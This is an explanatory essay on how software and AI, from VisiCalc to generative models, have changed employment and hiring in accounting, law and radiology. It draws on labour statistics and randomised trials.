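Until 1979 a spreadsheet was a sheet of paper, or several sheets taped together. Clerks, bookkeepers and accountants filled in the rows and columns by hand. To change one figure, they had to erase and recalculate every total that depended on it, and often do the same on a larger master sheet. Allen Sneider, an accountant in Boston in the 1970s, says in *How The Electronic Spreadsheet Revolutionized Business* (Goldstein, 2015) that a single change could take a day. Dan Bricklin, a student at Harvard Business School, wrote a program that recalculated everything at once. It went on sale as VisiCalc in October 1979, and Sneider was its first registered user.

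Spreadsheet software took over arithmetic and corrections, which required little of an accountant's expertise but filled much of a clerk's day. Clients then began asking accountants questions that had been too expensive to ask before, such as what would happen if they hired more people, cut a price or borrowed more. A company needs only one set of annual accounts, but it may want dozens of forecasts when each one takes minutes instead of a day.

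Suppose an accountant used to prepare two versions of a budget at eight hours each. With a spreadsheet, each version takes twenty minutes of thinking and checking, and the client asks for sixty. The total work grows from 16 hours to 20. If the client asked for only ten, it would shrink to just over three hours.

Spreadsheets also created the work of checking them, because an error in one formula spreads to every figure that depends on it. The BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything* reports that JP Morgan lost $6 billion partly because a spreadsheet divided a risk indicator by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the bank's risks look half as large as they were.

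### Where the 600,000 new accountants come from

People often say that the spreadsheet eliminated 400,000 accounting clerk jobs in the United States and created 600,000 jobs for accountants. The BBC gives these figures as changes since 1980 and credits Planet Money, an American public radio podcast. *So is the spreadsheet an example of job-destroying automation?* also credits Planet Money but dates the change to the 35 years after VisiCalc's launch, which would end in 2014. The source appears to be an episode that first ran in 2015, which the Florida radio station WUSF lists as *Episode 606* (2017). Goldstein, a member of the Planet Money team, told the same story on NPR's news programme in February 2015 but gave no job figures.

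Official statistics allow a rough check, although no single series covers the whole period. The government's monthly household survey, which asks people what work they do, has comparable figures for 1983 and 1999. The Census Bureau's *1990 Census Redistributed Occupation Data Compared to Census 2000 Occupation Data* puts the two censuses on the same job categories. The government's occupational handbook has job counts for later years. CareerPlanner's *Job Outlook for Accountants and Auditors* gives the 2016 count, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Accountants and Auditors* gives the counts for 2021 (in the 2022 edition) and 2024 (in the current edition). Data USA's *Accountants & auditors* has a separate count of the workforce.

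| Series | Period | Accountants and auditors | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly household survey | 1983 to 1999 | 1.11 million to 1.66 million | Up 50% |
| Census Bureau | 1990 to 2000 | 1.49 million to 1.76 million | Up 18% |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics handbook | 2016 to 2024 | 1.40 million to 1.58 million | Up 13% |
| Data USA | 2014 to 2024 | 1.93 million to 1.71 million | Down 11% |

The popular claim about spreadsheets is right about the direction of change. Between 1983 and 1999, the household survey shows about 553,000 more accountants and about 280,000 fewer bookkeeping clerks. But total employment grew by 32 per cent over the same period, and growth at that rate would have added about 358,000 accountants. Only the remaining 195,000 or so need an explanation particular to accounting, and spreadsheets can be only part of it, alongside changes in tax law, regulation and the size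 and complexity of companies.

Accountants did not get all the new work. Between the 1990 and 2000 censuses, the number of management analysts almost doubled, from 285,000 to 556,000, and the numbers of financial analysts and personal financial advisers each grew by about 90 per cent. Management analysts gained nearly as many people as accountants did, from a base less than a fifth the size. Many of these workers spend their time on the kind of "what if" question that the spreadsheet made quick to answer, so an estimate of its effect on employment would have to include them. It would also have to compare otherwise similar places or firms that adopted the spreadsheet at different times, whereas the two numbers from Planet Money are only changes in totals.

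The last two rows of the table probably differ because the jobs are counted differently. The handbook relies mostly on reports by employers, who classify their own posts. Household surveys rely on people's descriptions of their own jobs, and someone who keeps the books for a small company may well answer "accountant". If such people have been retiring or changing jobs, household counts would fall while employers' counts of accounting jobs kept rising. That would also help explain why the gap between the two counts shrank from more than half a million in the mid-2010s to about 135,000 in 2024, but the totals alone aren't enough to confirm it.

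### Bookkeeping and tax software

The next set of tools took over more of beginners' work. Bookkeeping programs such as QuickBooks record transactions, which clerks and junior accountants used to do, and produce reports from them. Tax programs such as TurboTax lead people through their own returns. Paid preparers used to do many of the simple returns. The Conference Board's *Decline in office and administrative support work suggests certain tasks and skills* links the shrinking number of financial clerks to integrated systems that now record ledger entries.

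Automation's early effect on tax preparers was small. According to the Census Bureau, their number rose by 11 per cent in the 1990s, about as fast as the labour force as a whole, while the number of accountants rose by 18 per cent. The larger effect seems to have come through what students chose to study. Friedman, Sutherland and Vetter found that accounting majors fell from 22 per cent of American undergraduate business degrees in 1990 to 14 per cent in 2021, while finance majors rose from 10 to 16 per cent.

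UCLA Anderson Review's *Technology's Hidden Role in the Accountant Shortage* describes how Friedman and colleagues tested whether software contributed to the shortage. They compared students' choices of major and entry-level wages between 2009 and 2019 with how much industries invested in software. Where software investment rose more, the number of accounting majors grew far more slowly, and the number of finance majors grew faster than that of other business majors. Wages followed the same pattern, with accounting graduates' pay falling behind that of finance graduates.

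One explanation for the shortage of accountants is that automation caused it, rather than the shortage leading firms to automate. Employers bought software to do the work of junior accountants, so they had little reason to raise starting pay, and students chose finance instead. Some years later, firms struggled to find experienced accountants because too few people had started at the bottom. In this account, software reduces the number of accountants without dismissals, and the reduction looks like a failure of recruitment.

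The rival explanation is that the profession became unattractive to recruits. Most American states require 150 hours of college credit for a licence as a certified public accountant (CPA), which usually means a fifth year of study, and finance and technology companies offer better starting salaries. Both explanations predict fewer accountants, but pay should rise if the only problem is that too few people want the job. Median pay for American accountants rose about 6 per cent, from $77,250 in 2021 to $81,680 in 2024, while consumer prices rose roughly 17 per cent. That favours weak demand for junior work over a pure shortage. The evidence is indirect because the median covers accountants of all ages. A study that relates software investment to degree choices also cannot rule out that something else drove both.

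### Machine learning in audit

In an audit, an outside accountant checks that a company's financial statements contain no serious errors. Junior staff used to do most of the underlying work, such as testing a sample of transactions, reading leases and counting stock. The Journal of Accountancy's *Artificial intelligence changing accounting* reports that by 2017 auditors at Deloitte could use AI tools to extract key terms from thousands of contracts, which let them examine all of a company's leases instead of a sample. In a separate experiment, drones and automated counting software cut the time for one kind of stock count from 681 hours to 19.

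Fedyk, Hodson, Khimich and Fedyk (2022) made the first large study of how AI affected audit firms. Firms do not publish what they spend on AI, so the economists inferred it from more than 310,000 résumés of staff at the 36 largest American audit firms from 2010 to 2019. They counted someone as an AI worker if the person's job description used terms such as "machine learning", or if the person produced AI patents, publications or awards while in the job. They measured a firm's investment as the rise in AI workers' share of its staff over three years. Across the firms, that share grew from 0.08 per cent in 2010 to 0.37 per cent in 2019.

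They then compared firms whose share had risen by different amounts. For a rise one standard deviation larger, a typical gap between firms, they found these differences:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Clients that later had to correct their published accounts (restatements) | 5% less likely |
| Audit fees after one, two and three years | 0.9%, 1.5% and 2.1% lower |
| Audit and tax staff after three and four years | 3.6% and 7.1% fewer |
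| Junior audit and tax staff after three and four years | 5.7% and 11.8% fewer |

Staff numbers did not change significantly in the first two years, and the number of managers and partners did not change significantly at any point. The gain in quality came from the auditors' own AI staff, while AI staff at the client companies made almost no difference. Partners whom the team interviewed gave similar accounts. One said that an average auditor now handles up to ten clients, compared with three a decade earlier. The demand formula predicts this loss of staff when the law fixes how many audits clients buy.

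The staffing effect is large enough to call for caution. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of AI workers is about 0.07 percentage points, or seven extra AI workers in a firm of 10,000. If half the firm's people are accountants, the estimate implies 180 fewer accountants after three years and 355 fewer after four. This is possible because seven specialists could build a tool that thousands of auditors use, and the partners interviewed described AI development as the work of small central teams. But firms that hired AI workers may also have been making other changes, such as moving routine work to cheaper offices abroad. The staffing estimates adjust for firm size and for membership of the Big Four (Deloitte, PwC, EY and KPMG), but not for offshoring, and they cover only staff in the United States.

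Law and Shen (2024), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?*, reached the opposite conclusion with the same definition of an AI worker. Using 407,000 résumés from 648 offices of 163 firms between 2011 and 2019, they compared how offices changed after hiring their first AI worker with how offices without one changed. Offices that hired one ended up with 4.3 per cent more auditors, mostly junior and mid-level. Law and Shen found no fall in fees. None of the 11 partners they interviewed thought AI had replaced auditors or would do so, and several thought it had added staff by bringing in business.

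When they repeated the earlier study's analysis, the staffing result depended on adjusting for firm size and Big Four status together. These are so closely correlated that including both may make the result look more certain than it is. They also point out that slower growth is not the same as decline, and the earlier study's own figures support this. Total staff at the 36 firms roughly doubled over the decade while the share who worked in audit and tax fell by 11 per cent, so the number of audit and tax staff must still have risen. Some of that doubling may only reflect more people putting their careers online.

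The office comparison also has weaknesses. An office that expects to grow may hire AI specialists and auditors in the same year. AI tools also spread from national centres to every office, so offices without AI workers were probably using them too, and the comparison would miss any job losses common to all offices. An office that uses its technology to win clients takes them from another auditor, much as a law firm does when it cuts its fees.

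Both studies may be right about what they measured. Firms that invested in AI could have added auditors where they were winning clients, while recruiting fewer beginners nationally than they otherwise would have. Law and Shen quote a Big Four employee from earlier research who expected much the same: "You probably just would not hire as fast". Both studies cover years only up to 2019, before generative AI.

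### Generative AI and the monthly close

The new tools first reached the everyday bookkeeping of small companies. For *Human + AI in Accounting*, Choi and Xie (2025) surveyed 277 accountants and worked with an AI accounting software company that gave them data on hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms. The company's software classifies transactions, summarises contracts and flags anomalies. Only about 10 per cent of the accountants surveyed used AI in their daily routines, and another 10 per cent had never tried it, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*.

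PYMNTS's *Does Gen AI in Accounting Live up to the Hype?* reports that accountants who used AI supported 55 per cent more clients a week than those who did not, and logged 21 per cent more billable hours. They moved 3.5 hours a week, about 8.5 per cent of their time, from data entry to other work. Firms finalised each month's accounts 7.5 days sooner. They also sorted transactions into 12 per cent more categories, so a client might see bonuses and benefits separately instead of one line for payroll.

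The 55 per cent figure refers to the number of clients an accountant works on in a typical week, not the total number they have. CFO Brew's *Accountants are benefitting from AI* reports that the number of unique clients did not differ significantly between AI users and non-users. An accountant with 20 clients who used to work on ten of them in a typical week might now work on 15 or 16. Clients get more frequent attention and faster accounts, but the accountant has no more clients than before.

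If output per accountant had really risen by 55 per cent and clients wanted no more work than before, firms would need 35 per cent fewer accountants. If firms cut the 8.5 per cent of time that moved off data entry, they would need 8.5 per cent fewer. If they use that time to serve the same clients better, as these firms seem to have done, they need as many as before.

Experienced accountants were better at catching the tool's mistakes. Murray (2025) reports in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff* that senior accountants tended to step in when the software's confidence score for a suggestion dropped, while junior staff more often accepted suggestions it had flagged as uncertain. CFO Dive quotes the researchers as saying that less experienced staff also sometimes ignored good suggestions. Both mistakes reduced what they gained from the tool. This adds weight to Autor's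 question about how beginners will acquire judgement once software does the routine work.

The study cannot show what AI does to headcount. The accountants and firms using AI had chosen to use it, and they may have been better organised or busier to begin with. Choi and Xie acknowledge this problem in their registration of the study and plan to address part of it with an experiment that assigns tools at random. Their listed outcomes include job satisfaction and whether accountants stay, but not how many people firms hire. A comparison of individual accountants also leaves out anyone a firm decided not to recruit. Murray notes that firms were using the tools mainly for bookkeeping and little for audit, tax strategy or valuation.

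### Graduate intake and its other causes

If tools reduce the number of accountants, the fall will probably appear first in recruitment. In the résumé data for the large audit firms, 62 per cent of staff were junior, 26 per cent were managers or team leaders, and 12 per cent were directors or partners. Juniors leave or are promoted within a few years, so a firm can reduce their number without dismissing anyone. For example, a hypothetical firm with 620 juniors who each stay for four years needs 155 recruits a year. To have 11.8 per cent fewer juniors after four years, the fall that the audit study associates with AI investment, it could recruit 137 a year instead.

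Causes other than AI could produce the same drop in recruitment. Offshoring would cut junior posts in the United States but leave the firm's worldwide headcount steady, because it would hire for the same tasks elsewhere. Weak demand for accounting would reduce hiring of experienced staff as well as beginners. A shortage of graduates would leave vacancies unfilled and push up starting pay. AI should remove junior posts in the tasks that the tools do best, wherever those posts are, while leaving senior staff in place and raising output per person. A falling graduate intake at one of the Big Four is consistent with all of these explanations, and a firm has reasons to prefer some of them in public.

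Generative AI came too late to be the main cause of the longer decline in accounting. UCLA Anderson Review cites a Bloomberg analysis of official data that found 340,000 fewer accountants than five years earlier, and the accounting share of business degrees had been falling since about 2015. Choi and Xie cite the consultancy Gartner, which put adoption of generative AI in accounting at only 5 per cent in 2023. Older software, the cost of qualifying and competition from finance were affecting the profession well before generative AI could have had much effect.

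Overall demand does not look weak either. The handbook's count of accounting jobs grew by 130,000, or 9 per cent, between 2021 and 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had projected growth of 6 per cent for the whole decade from 2021, and its 2016 projection was also too low. Only 23 per cent of accountants work for firms that sell accounting, tax, bookkeeping or payroll services, and the rest work in companies, government and elsewhere. Large audit firms could therefore recruit fewer graduates for years while the profession kept growing.

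AI seems to be changing whom companies look for in their own accounting departments. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *AI and the accounting profession* describes research showing that companies are hiring fewer people for traditional accounting work and more to automate it. The shift is still small, with AI roles below 3 per cent of postings in each area of accounting. The researchers found slightly more accurate tax forecasts but no meaningful change in profitability or restatements. This agrees with the audit study, which found that clients' use of AI did little to improve the quality of their accounts.

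The Bureau projects 5 per cent employment growth between 2024 and 2034 and does not expect automation to reduce overall demand. The forecast implies about 7,300 additional jobs a year but 124,200 openings, nearly all to replace people who retire or change occupation. If employers left one opening in ten unfilled, the profession would lose about 5,100 jobs a year instead of gaining 7,300, even if no accountant were dismissed.

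## Law

Lawyers got their first research databases in the 1970s, a few years before accountants got the spreadsheet. Until then, they used printed indexes to find earlier cases on a point of law. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) argue in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that databases made the search much quicker but did not replace the core skill of analysing the cases and applying them to the client's problem. In terms of the expertise model, the software took over an inexpert task. Legal employment grew quickly in the 1970s and 1980s, but Reshef and Slattery attribute that growth to new federal legislation.

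### Software that searches documents

Document search software looked more threatening because it did work that filled junior lawyers' and paralegals' days. In American litigation, each side must hand over the documents the other is entitled to see, a process called discovery, and somebody has to decide which documents qualify. Email and electronic files made this an enormous job in the 1990s. Lawyers first tried keyword searches, but the results were poor. Remus and Levy (2017) explain in *Can Robots Be Lawyers?* that a search for "automobile" misses a document that mentions only a "vehicle", while a search for "chip" returns documents about paint and chocolate as well as computers.

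With newer software, known as predictive coding, lawyers read a sample of one or two thousand documents and mark each as relevant or not. The software works out which words and phrases go with the lawyers' choices and uses them to score the remaining documents, which may number in the millions. In 2011 the New York Times published an article titled "Armies of Expensive Lawyers, Replaced by Cheaper Software", and the following year a federal judge accepted predictive coding as a way for a party to meet its duties in discovery.

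Official counts show no such collapse. The government's occupational handbook lists about 188,000 paralegals and legal assistants in 2000 and about 376,000 in 2024. The number of lawyers rose from about 681,000 to about 865,000, while total employment grew by a little under a fifth. Paralegals had seemed most at risk, but their number rose from 28 to 43 for every 100 lawyers. These totals don't isolate the effect of the software, because they include paralegals who never review documents, and because firms under pressure to cut costs may have moved work from junior lawyers to paralegals.

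Remus and Levy's interviews give more direct evidence about the people who reviewed documents. By 2004, firms could hire contract lawyers, who work on temporary terms, to sort digital documents for much less than their own associates (salaried lawyers below the rank of partner) would cost. Lawyers in charge of discovery said that predictive coding had since replaced contract lawyers in some parts of the work, but that the volume of documents had grown enough to keep the number of contract lawyers steady. Cheaper review may have encouraged larger document requests, as the demand formula would predict, but companies were also writing more email, which would have added work even if review had not become cheaper.

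### An estimate from lawyers' invoices

Some years before generative AI, Remus and Levy also estimated how many hours software could remove from law firms. Other writers had predicted mass displacement without knowing how lawyers spent their time. Remus and Levy used invoices that law firms sent to corporate clients between 2012 and early 2015, which totaled $2.31 billion for 2014 alone. Each entry carried one of 114 billing codes, which they grouped into 13 tasks.

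They then interviewed software developers and lawyers and judged whether existing or near-term tools would have a strong, moderate or light effect on each task. To turn these labels into percentages, they assumed that document review software would replace 85 per cent of the hours, a deliberately high figure. For moderate effects they took 19 per cent from a case study of search software at a large bank, and for light effects 5 per cent from a study of electronic medical records. In firms with more than 1,000 lawyers the calculation looks like this:

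| Effect | Tasks | Share of hours | Assumed saving | Fall in total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Document review | 4.1% | 85% | 3.5 points |
| Moderate | Legal analysis and strategy, drafting, case administration, due diligence, research | 39.7% | 19% | 7.5 points |
| Light | Court work, legal writing, advising clients, investigating facts, negotiation and others | 56.0% | 5% | 2.8 points |

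The rounded figures in the last column add up to about 14 points, while Remus and Levy report that hours would fall by 13 per cent if firms adopted every tool at once. They thought it more realistic to spread adoption over five years, which would reduce hours by 2.5 per cent a year. Legal work would have to grow at that rate to keep hours level.

Document review took up only about 4 per cent of lawyers' hours, so automating nearly all of it would remove few hours. The share was already low in 2012, before predictive coding was common, when the largest firms billed only 6 per cent of their time to the task. Clients had by then moved most of it to contract lawyers and cheaper suppliers. Remus and Levy blamed the weak market for lawyers mainly on oversupply. Between 2007 and 2013 the value of legal services fell by 0.6 per cent a year after inflation, while the number of lawyers grew by 1.9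 per cent a year.

The estimate is weakest for legal analysis and strategy, where the figure for the saving comes from a bank. That category is also the largest part of the estimate, at 5.4 of the 14 points. The invoices also leave out contract lawyers and solo practitioners, who make up about 40 per cent of the profession and do much of the routine work for individuals. Remus and Levy found no strong link between how easily software could do a task and how junior the lawyers doing it were, because new associates spend a lot of time on interviews and other fact-finding. Applying their percentages to each rank's hours gives a slightly larger fall for junior lawyers, at about 17 per cent for associates in their first two years, compared with 14 per cent for other associates and 12 per cent for partners.

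### Trials of generative AI

Remus and Levy put legal writing among the tasks that software would barely affect. Choi and colleagues tested similar work in the summer of 2023, in the first randomised trial of a language model on legal tasks. They gave 60 law students at the University of Minnesota several hours of training on OpenAI's GPT-4, then chose at random which assignments each student would do with it. They graded the results without knowing which had been done with AI.

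| Task | Change in time | Change in grade (4-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint that opens a lawsuit | −24.1% | +0.17 |
| Contract | −32.1% | +0.24 |
| Section of an employee handbook | −21.1% | +0.07 |
| Memo to a client | −11.8% | −0.07 |

GPT-4 saved fast and slow students about the same amount of time. On the tasks where it improved quality most, weaker students gained more than stronger ones.

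Newer tools made the work better as well as faster. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 127 students. According to Michigan Law (2025), each student did two of six tasks without AI, two with o1-preview, an OpenAI model that plans before it answers, and two with Vincent AI, which draws its answers from a library of legal sources. The tasks included analysing a complaint and writing to a client. LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), which covers an earlier version of the paper, reports that students finished five of the six tasks 12 to 28 per cent faster with o1-preview and 14 to 37 per cent faster with Vincent. Quality rose on four tasks, by 10 to 28 per cent with o1-preview and 8 to 15 per cent with Vincent, but not on the one contract, a non-disclosure agreement. The work done with o1-preview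 contained 11 hallucinations (invented cases or facts), compared with 3 in the work done with Vincent.

The published version reports productivity gains of 50 to 130 per cent on five of the six tasks. These figures are too large to use as the productivity factor in the demand formula, because even the biggest time saving in the trial, 37 per cent, would raise output per hour by only 59 per cent. The rest of the gain evidently reflects better work, which pleases clients but doesn't by itself let a firm employ fewer lawyers.

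The time a tool saves also depends on how it presents its output. *Building a Better Lawyer* (2024), an experiment with 206 law students, found that AI highlighting of the important passages in a complaint cut the time for a task by 30 per cent with no loss of quality. AI summaries of the same complaints made no difference, perhaps because readers had to check them against the original.

Applying the trial results to the invoice estimate would raise the estimated fall in hours from 14 to about 18 per cent. This assumes that legal writing, drafting, research and analysis, which made up about 45 per cent of hours in the largest firms, would each take a quarter less time, and that everything else stayed as Remus and Levy assumed. Actual savings could be larger, since all the tools tested are now well behind the best models. They could also be smaller, because the students worked on short, self-contained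 assignments with the sources supplied, and none of them had to answer to a client or a judge for a mistake.

### Errors and checking

Experienced lawyers at a public defenders' office put 100 questions to NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports that 66 per cent of the answers had problems, including a failure to deal with nuances of legal context. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) found that research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two main legal publishers, hallucinated between 17 and 33 per cent of the time, although the companies had advertised them as avoiding hallucinations.

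Models have improved a great deal since then, but they still often fail at long assignments. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) cites an October 2026 test by the evaluation company Vals AI in which the leading model fully completed about a quarter of a set of realistic legal matters. Even a model that met each of ten independent requirements 87 per cent of the time would get all ten right on only a quarter of matters. A lawyer would have to fix just one or two points in most of the rest, which may be much quicker than starting from nothing, provided the lawyer can find the errors.

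Where clients or courts have received too little care, better tools can improve the work instead of reducing headcount. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County receives up to 30,000 requests a year from companies seeking default judgments against debtors who never responded. Its lawyers have about four minutes to check each one. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. The court should have refused judgment outright in 4 per cent of them, awarded less in 10 per cent, and made the company correct errors first in 32 per cent.

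Researchers built an assistant that checks each legal requirement and cites the passage it relied on, and tested it with 66 law students. Those who used it were 25.9 per cent faster and 6.0 per cent more accurate on the average requirement. The court now spends about four minutes checking each case, or about 2,000 hours a year, which is roughly one person's job. The research assistants who did the audit took about 14 minutes a case. If court staff were as thorough and the tool saved them a quarter of the time, checking would take about 5,200 hours a year. A court that used the tool to check cases this thoroughly would need more staff, though a court short of money could use it to keep its current level of checking with fewer.

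### Whether beginners still learn

Autor's question about how newcomers will acquire judgement has had one direct test in law. In April 2026 four Minnesota professors, Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz, published a trial with about 100 students. According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* (2026), some students used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a memo that derived a single rule from five legal sources, while others wrote it without AI. Both groups then answered questions and applied the rule to new facts in a second memo, all without AI. Everyone then had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

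The professors expected early use of AI to weaken later understanding, but the students who had used it did better on the second memo. Schwarcz told Law360 (*In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*) that AI had given them a firmer grasp of the legal framework. But students could consult their first memo while writing the second, so the AI group may have done better because it had better notes. When everyone revised with AI, weak memos improved and strong ones got worse. The trial is reassuring about a single assignment, but the effect may be different for a lawyer who delegates first drafts for five years.

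### People and companies that use fewer lawyers

Cheaper drafting can also help people do without a lawyer. Excluding cases brought by prisoners, at least one side represented itself in 9.5 to 12.1 per cent of American federal civil cases each year between 2005 and 2022, and in 16.8 per cent in the year to September 2025. Zhang and colleagues compared this rise with the trend in prisoners' cases in the same 89 court districts, which would reflect any change in local rules or fees. Relative to prisoners' cases, self-representation had risen by 6.6 percentage points since 2022, or 5.7 after they allowed for an earlier trend. The increase was largest where people must write their own complaint. In civil rights suits, the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer reached 38 per cent, compared with an average of 26 per cent between 2010 and 2022. Self-representation did not rise in California's small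 claims courts, where the complaint is a one-page form.

The pattern fits AI well, although most of the increase came in a single year. From 2022 to 2025, cases with a self-represented party grew by 86 per cent, but cases without one also grew, by 21 per cent, so the increase doesn't mean that lawyers lost those clients. Many of the new self-represented litigants had probably been going without legal help because they couldn't afford a lawyer, and software met that demand. Some of the new suits will also create work for lawyers on the other side, through Mabry's ratchet effect.

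Companies could also use AI to bring work in-house, which would move lawyers' jobs from law firms to clients, but this hasn't shown up in employment figures. Lawyers working outside law firms made up 28.7 per cent of privately employed lawyers in 2019 and 29.0 per cent in 2024. Zhang and colleagues also found no systematic evidence that billable hours had fallen faster after 2022 in the specialties where AI performs best. Patent and tax work began shrinking before generative AI. All three researchers work for a company that produces legal AI benchmarks, but their finding that AI has had little effect so far does little to promote its products.

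### Lawyers already in practice

Total employment in American legal services is still rising. Mehta (2026), in *Legal Hiring Is Up. Just Not for Everyone*, reports about 1,245,000 jobs in July 2026, 21,700 (1.8 per cent) more than a year earlier. The count covers everyone on the payroll, from partners to receptionists, so employment could be falling in one group and rising in another.

Law firms say they are buying AI and keeping their lawyers. In a survey for Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Bet on Both AI and Humans, for Now* (2026), 87 firms reported investing in new technology and 61 reported expanding their offices. One of them, Ballard Spahr, developed two AI platforms while its headcount grew by more than 20 per cent in a year. Leases and statements of intent are weak evidence about the long run, and several managers qualified their statements with "at this time". Adam Feldman, a consultant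 to law firms, said many partners remain reluctant to rely on AI, so much of what firms have bought has yet to change how they work.

The largest American firms billed almost the same number of hours in 2025 as in 2024, even though their revenue grew by 13 per cent. Smaller, cheaper firms gained more work. The flat hours could mean that AI is saving time, or equally that clients are sending work to cheaper firms, a shift that began well before generative AI.

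### New lawyers

The clearest change is in recruitment. NALP, an association of legal recruiters and law school careers staff, tracks each graduating class. Gray and Taylor (2026), in *Jobs & JDs*, found that 92.8 per cent of the class of 2025 had jobs by March 2026, the second-highest rate on record, and that a record 84.6 per cent had jobs as lawyers. Yet almost every kind of employer hired fewer graduates.

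| Employer | Class of 2025 hired | Change from class of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All employers | 32,619 | −7.7% |
| Law firms of all sizes | 19,869 | −4.5% |
| Law firms with more than 500 lawyers | 6,588 | −7.5% |
| Judges (clerkships) | 3,253 | −8.3% |
| Public interest organisations | 2,945 | −13.9% |
| Business | 2,180 | −11.9% |
| Federal government, excluding clerkships | 692 | −37.0% |

The class was 7.0 per cent smaller, so the employment rate barely changed. If jobs had fallen only in proportion to the number of graduates, the class would have found about 240 more. Two causes of the fall in jobs were unrelated to AI. The federal government alone hired about 400 fewer graduates, after the Trump administration froze recruitment in January 2025 and agencies withdrew offers, and cuts to federal grants and contracts reduced hiring by public interest organisations.

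The fall in hiring at firms with more than 500 lawyers, their first since the class of 2014, needs a separate explanation. These firms probably wanted fewer graduates. The class of 2025 was smaller than the class before, and they hired almost the same share of it (18.2 per cent, compared with 18.3 per cent). But they paid most of their beginners $225,000 a year, so they could have filled their places from a smaller class if they had wanted to.

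AI is an unlikely reason for that choice. Large firms find most of their new lawyers through summer programmes for second-year students, and they chose most of the class of 2025 in 2023, when few lawyers used generative AI for serious work. They had also just been through a hiring boom. The median starting salary in law firms rose from $131,500 for the class of 2021 to $165,000 for the class of 2023, and the class of 2024 took a record number of law firm jobs. A correction after that boom would have looked much the same. Some large firms also raised starting salaries to $235,000 in June 2026, which they would have had little reason to do if they no longer needed beginners.

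A longer series shows recruitment levelling off before AI spread. Artificial Lawyer's *New Associate Hiring is Flat* (2026) reports figures from the data company SurePoint for the 200 American firms with the highest revenue, which hired 7,489 graduates in 2022, 7,640 in 2023, 7,417 in 2024 and 7,426 in 2025. SurePoint's figures show no drop in 2025, probably because they cover a different group of firms and count by calendar year instead of graduating class. The firms' revenues grew by tens of billions of dollars over the same four years, so graduate hiring fell relative to revenue.

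Firms have been hiring experienced lawyers from each other instead. Global Legal Post's *Demand for AI experience drives lateral associate hiring increase, study finds* (2026) reports that these "lateral" hires made up 51 per cent of the associates these firms recruited in 2025, the third year in five that they outnumbered graduates. Firms want them partly for their experience with AI, but experienced lawyers also need less training and earn the firm more. Clients were objecting to paying for beginners long before ChatGPT. In 2011 a fifth of corporate legal departments refused to let lawyers in their first two years work on their matters.

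AI is a more plausible cause of the decline expected for the class of 2026. Firms took on fewer summer students in 2025, when many were using the tools at scale, and Gray and Taylor expect this to reduce jobs for that class. In a Citi survey, 86 per cent of large firms planned to employ more associates by the end of 2027, but only 35 per cent planned to take more first-year lawyers. A firm cutting back because it feared a recession would plan to shrink both groups. Adding associates but not beginners is consistent with AI doing the simplest work, but also with firms' older preference for experienced hires. Gray leaves open whether the decline is a temporary correction or the start of a structural shift. The difference should show in a few years. Firms that depend on hiring each other's associates need somebody to train new ones, so a shortage should eventually push graduate recruitment back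 up unless AI has reduced the need for them.

### Support staff

Law firms have been most willing to cite AI when cutting staff who aren't lawyers. Baker McKenzie, one of the world's largest firms, proposed cutting roles in departments including research, marketing and secretarial work. Global Legal Post's *Baker McKenzie cites AI as it prepares to cut business services roles* reports that the cuts could affect hundreds of people but less than 10 per cent of business services staff worldwide. The firm said it was rethinking how it worked, "including through our use of AI". A few months earlier, Clifford Chance had cut about 50 roles, a tenth of its business services staff in Britain, and Freshfields had cited AI when it laid off paralegals at a support centre in Manchester.

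Baker McKenzie had another reason to economise. According to ABA Journal's *Could BigLaw blame AI for staffing cuts?*, 62.1 per cent of its more than 12,000 people in 2024 were not lawyers, compared with an average of 48.5 per cent at the 100 highest-earning American firms. Even if it cut a tenth of its non-lawyers, they would still make up about 60 per cent of the firm. With a share so far above its competitors', the firm might have made these cuts without any new technology. Most of the recruitment and staffing experts quoted by the journal took this view, and one called AI "a very convenient boogeyman to blame". Another thought AI had exposed inefficiencies that firms were already under pressure to fix.

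Overheads are a weaker explanation for the job cuts at Freshfields, because the paralegals who lost their jobs supported legal work directly. The cuts fit the expectation that AI would take over routine document work. But cuts at one centre in one city are weak evidence about an occupation that doubled in size while earlier software was doing some of the same tasks.

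## Medicine

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told a conference that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has instead grown by about 10 per cent, and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025.

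Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. That narrower forecast has proved more accurate. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a comparison in which an AI system working alone outperformed 61 per cent of 101 radiologists at reading mammograms (breast X-rays). Yet software that reads some images as well as most specialists has not reduced the number of specialists.

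Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* reports that Malhotra and colleagues counted 38,306 practising radiologists in 2022, 12 per cent more than in 2010. The population grew almost as fast, so the number per 100,000 Americans rose only from 11.1 to 11.5.

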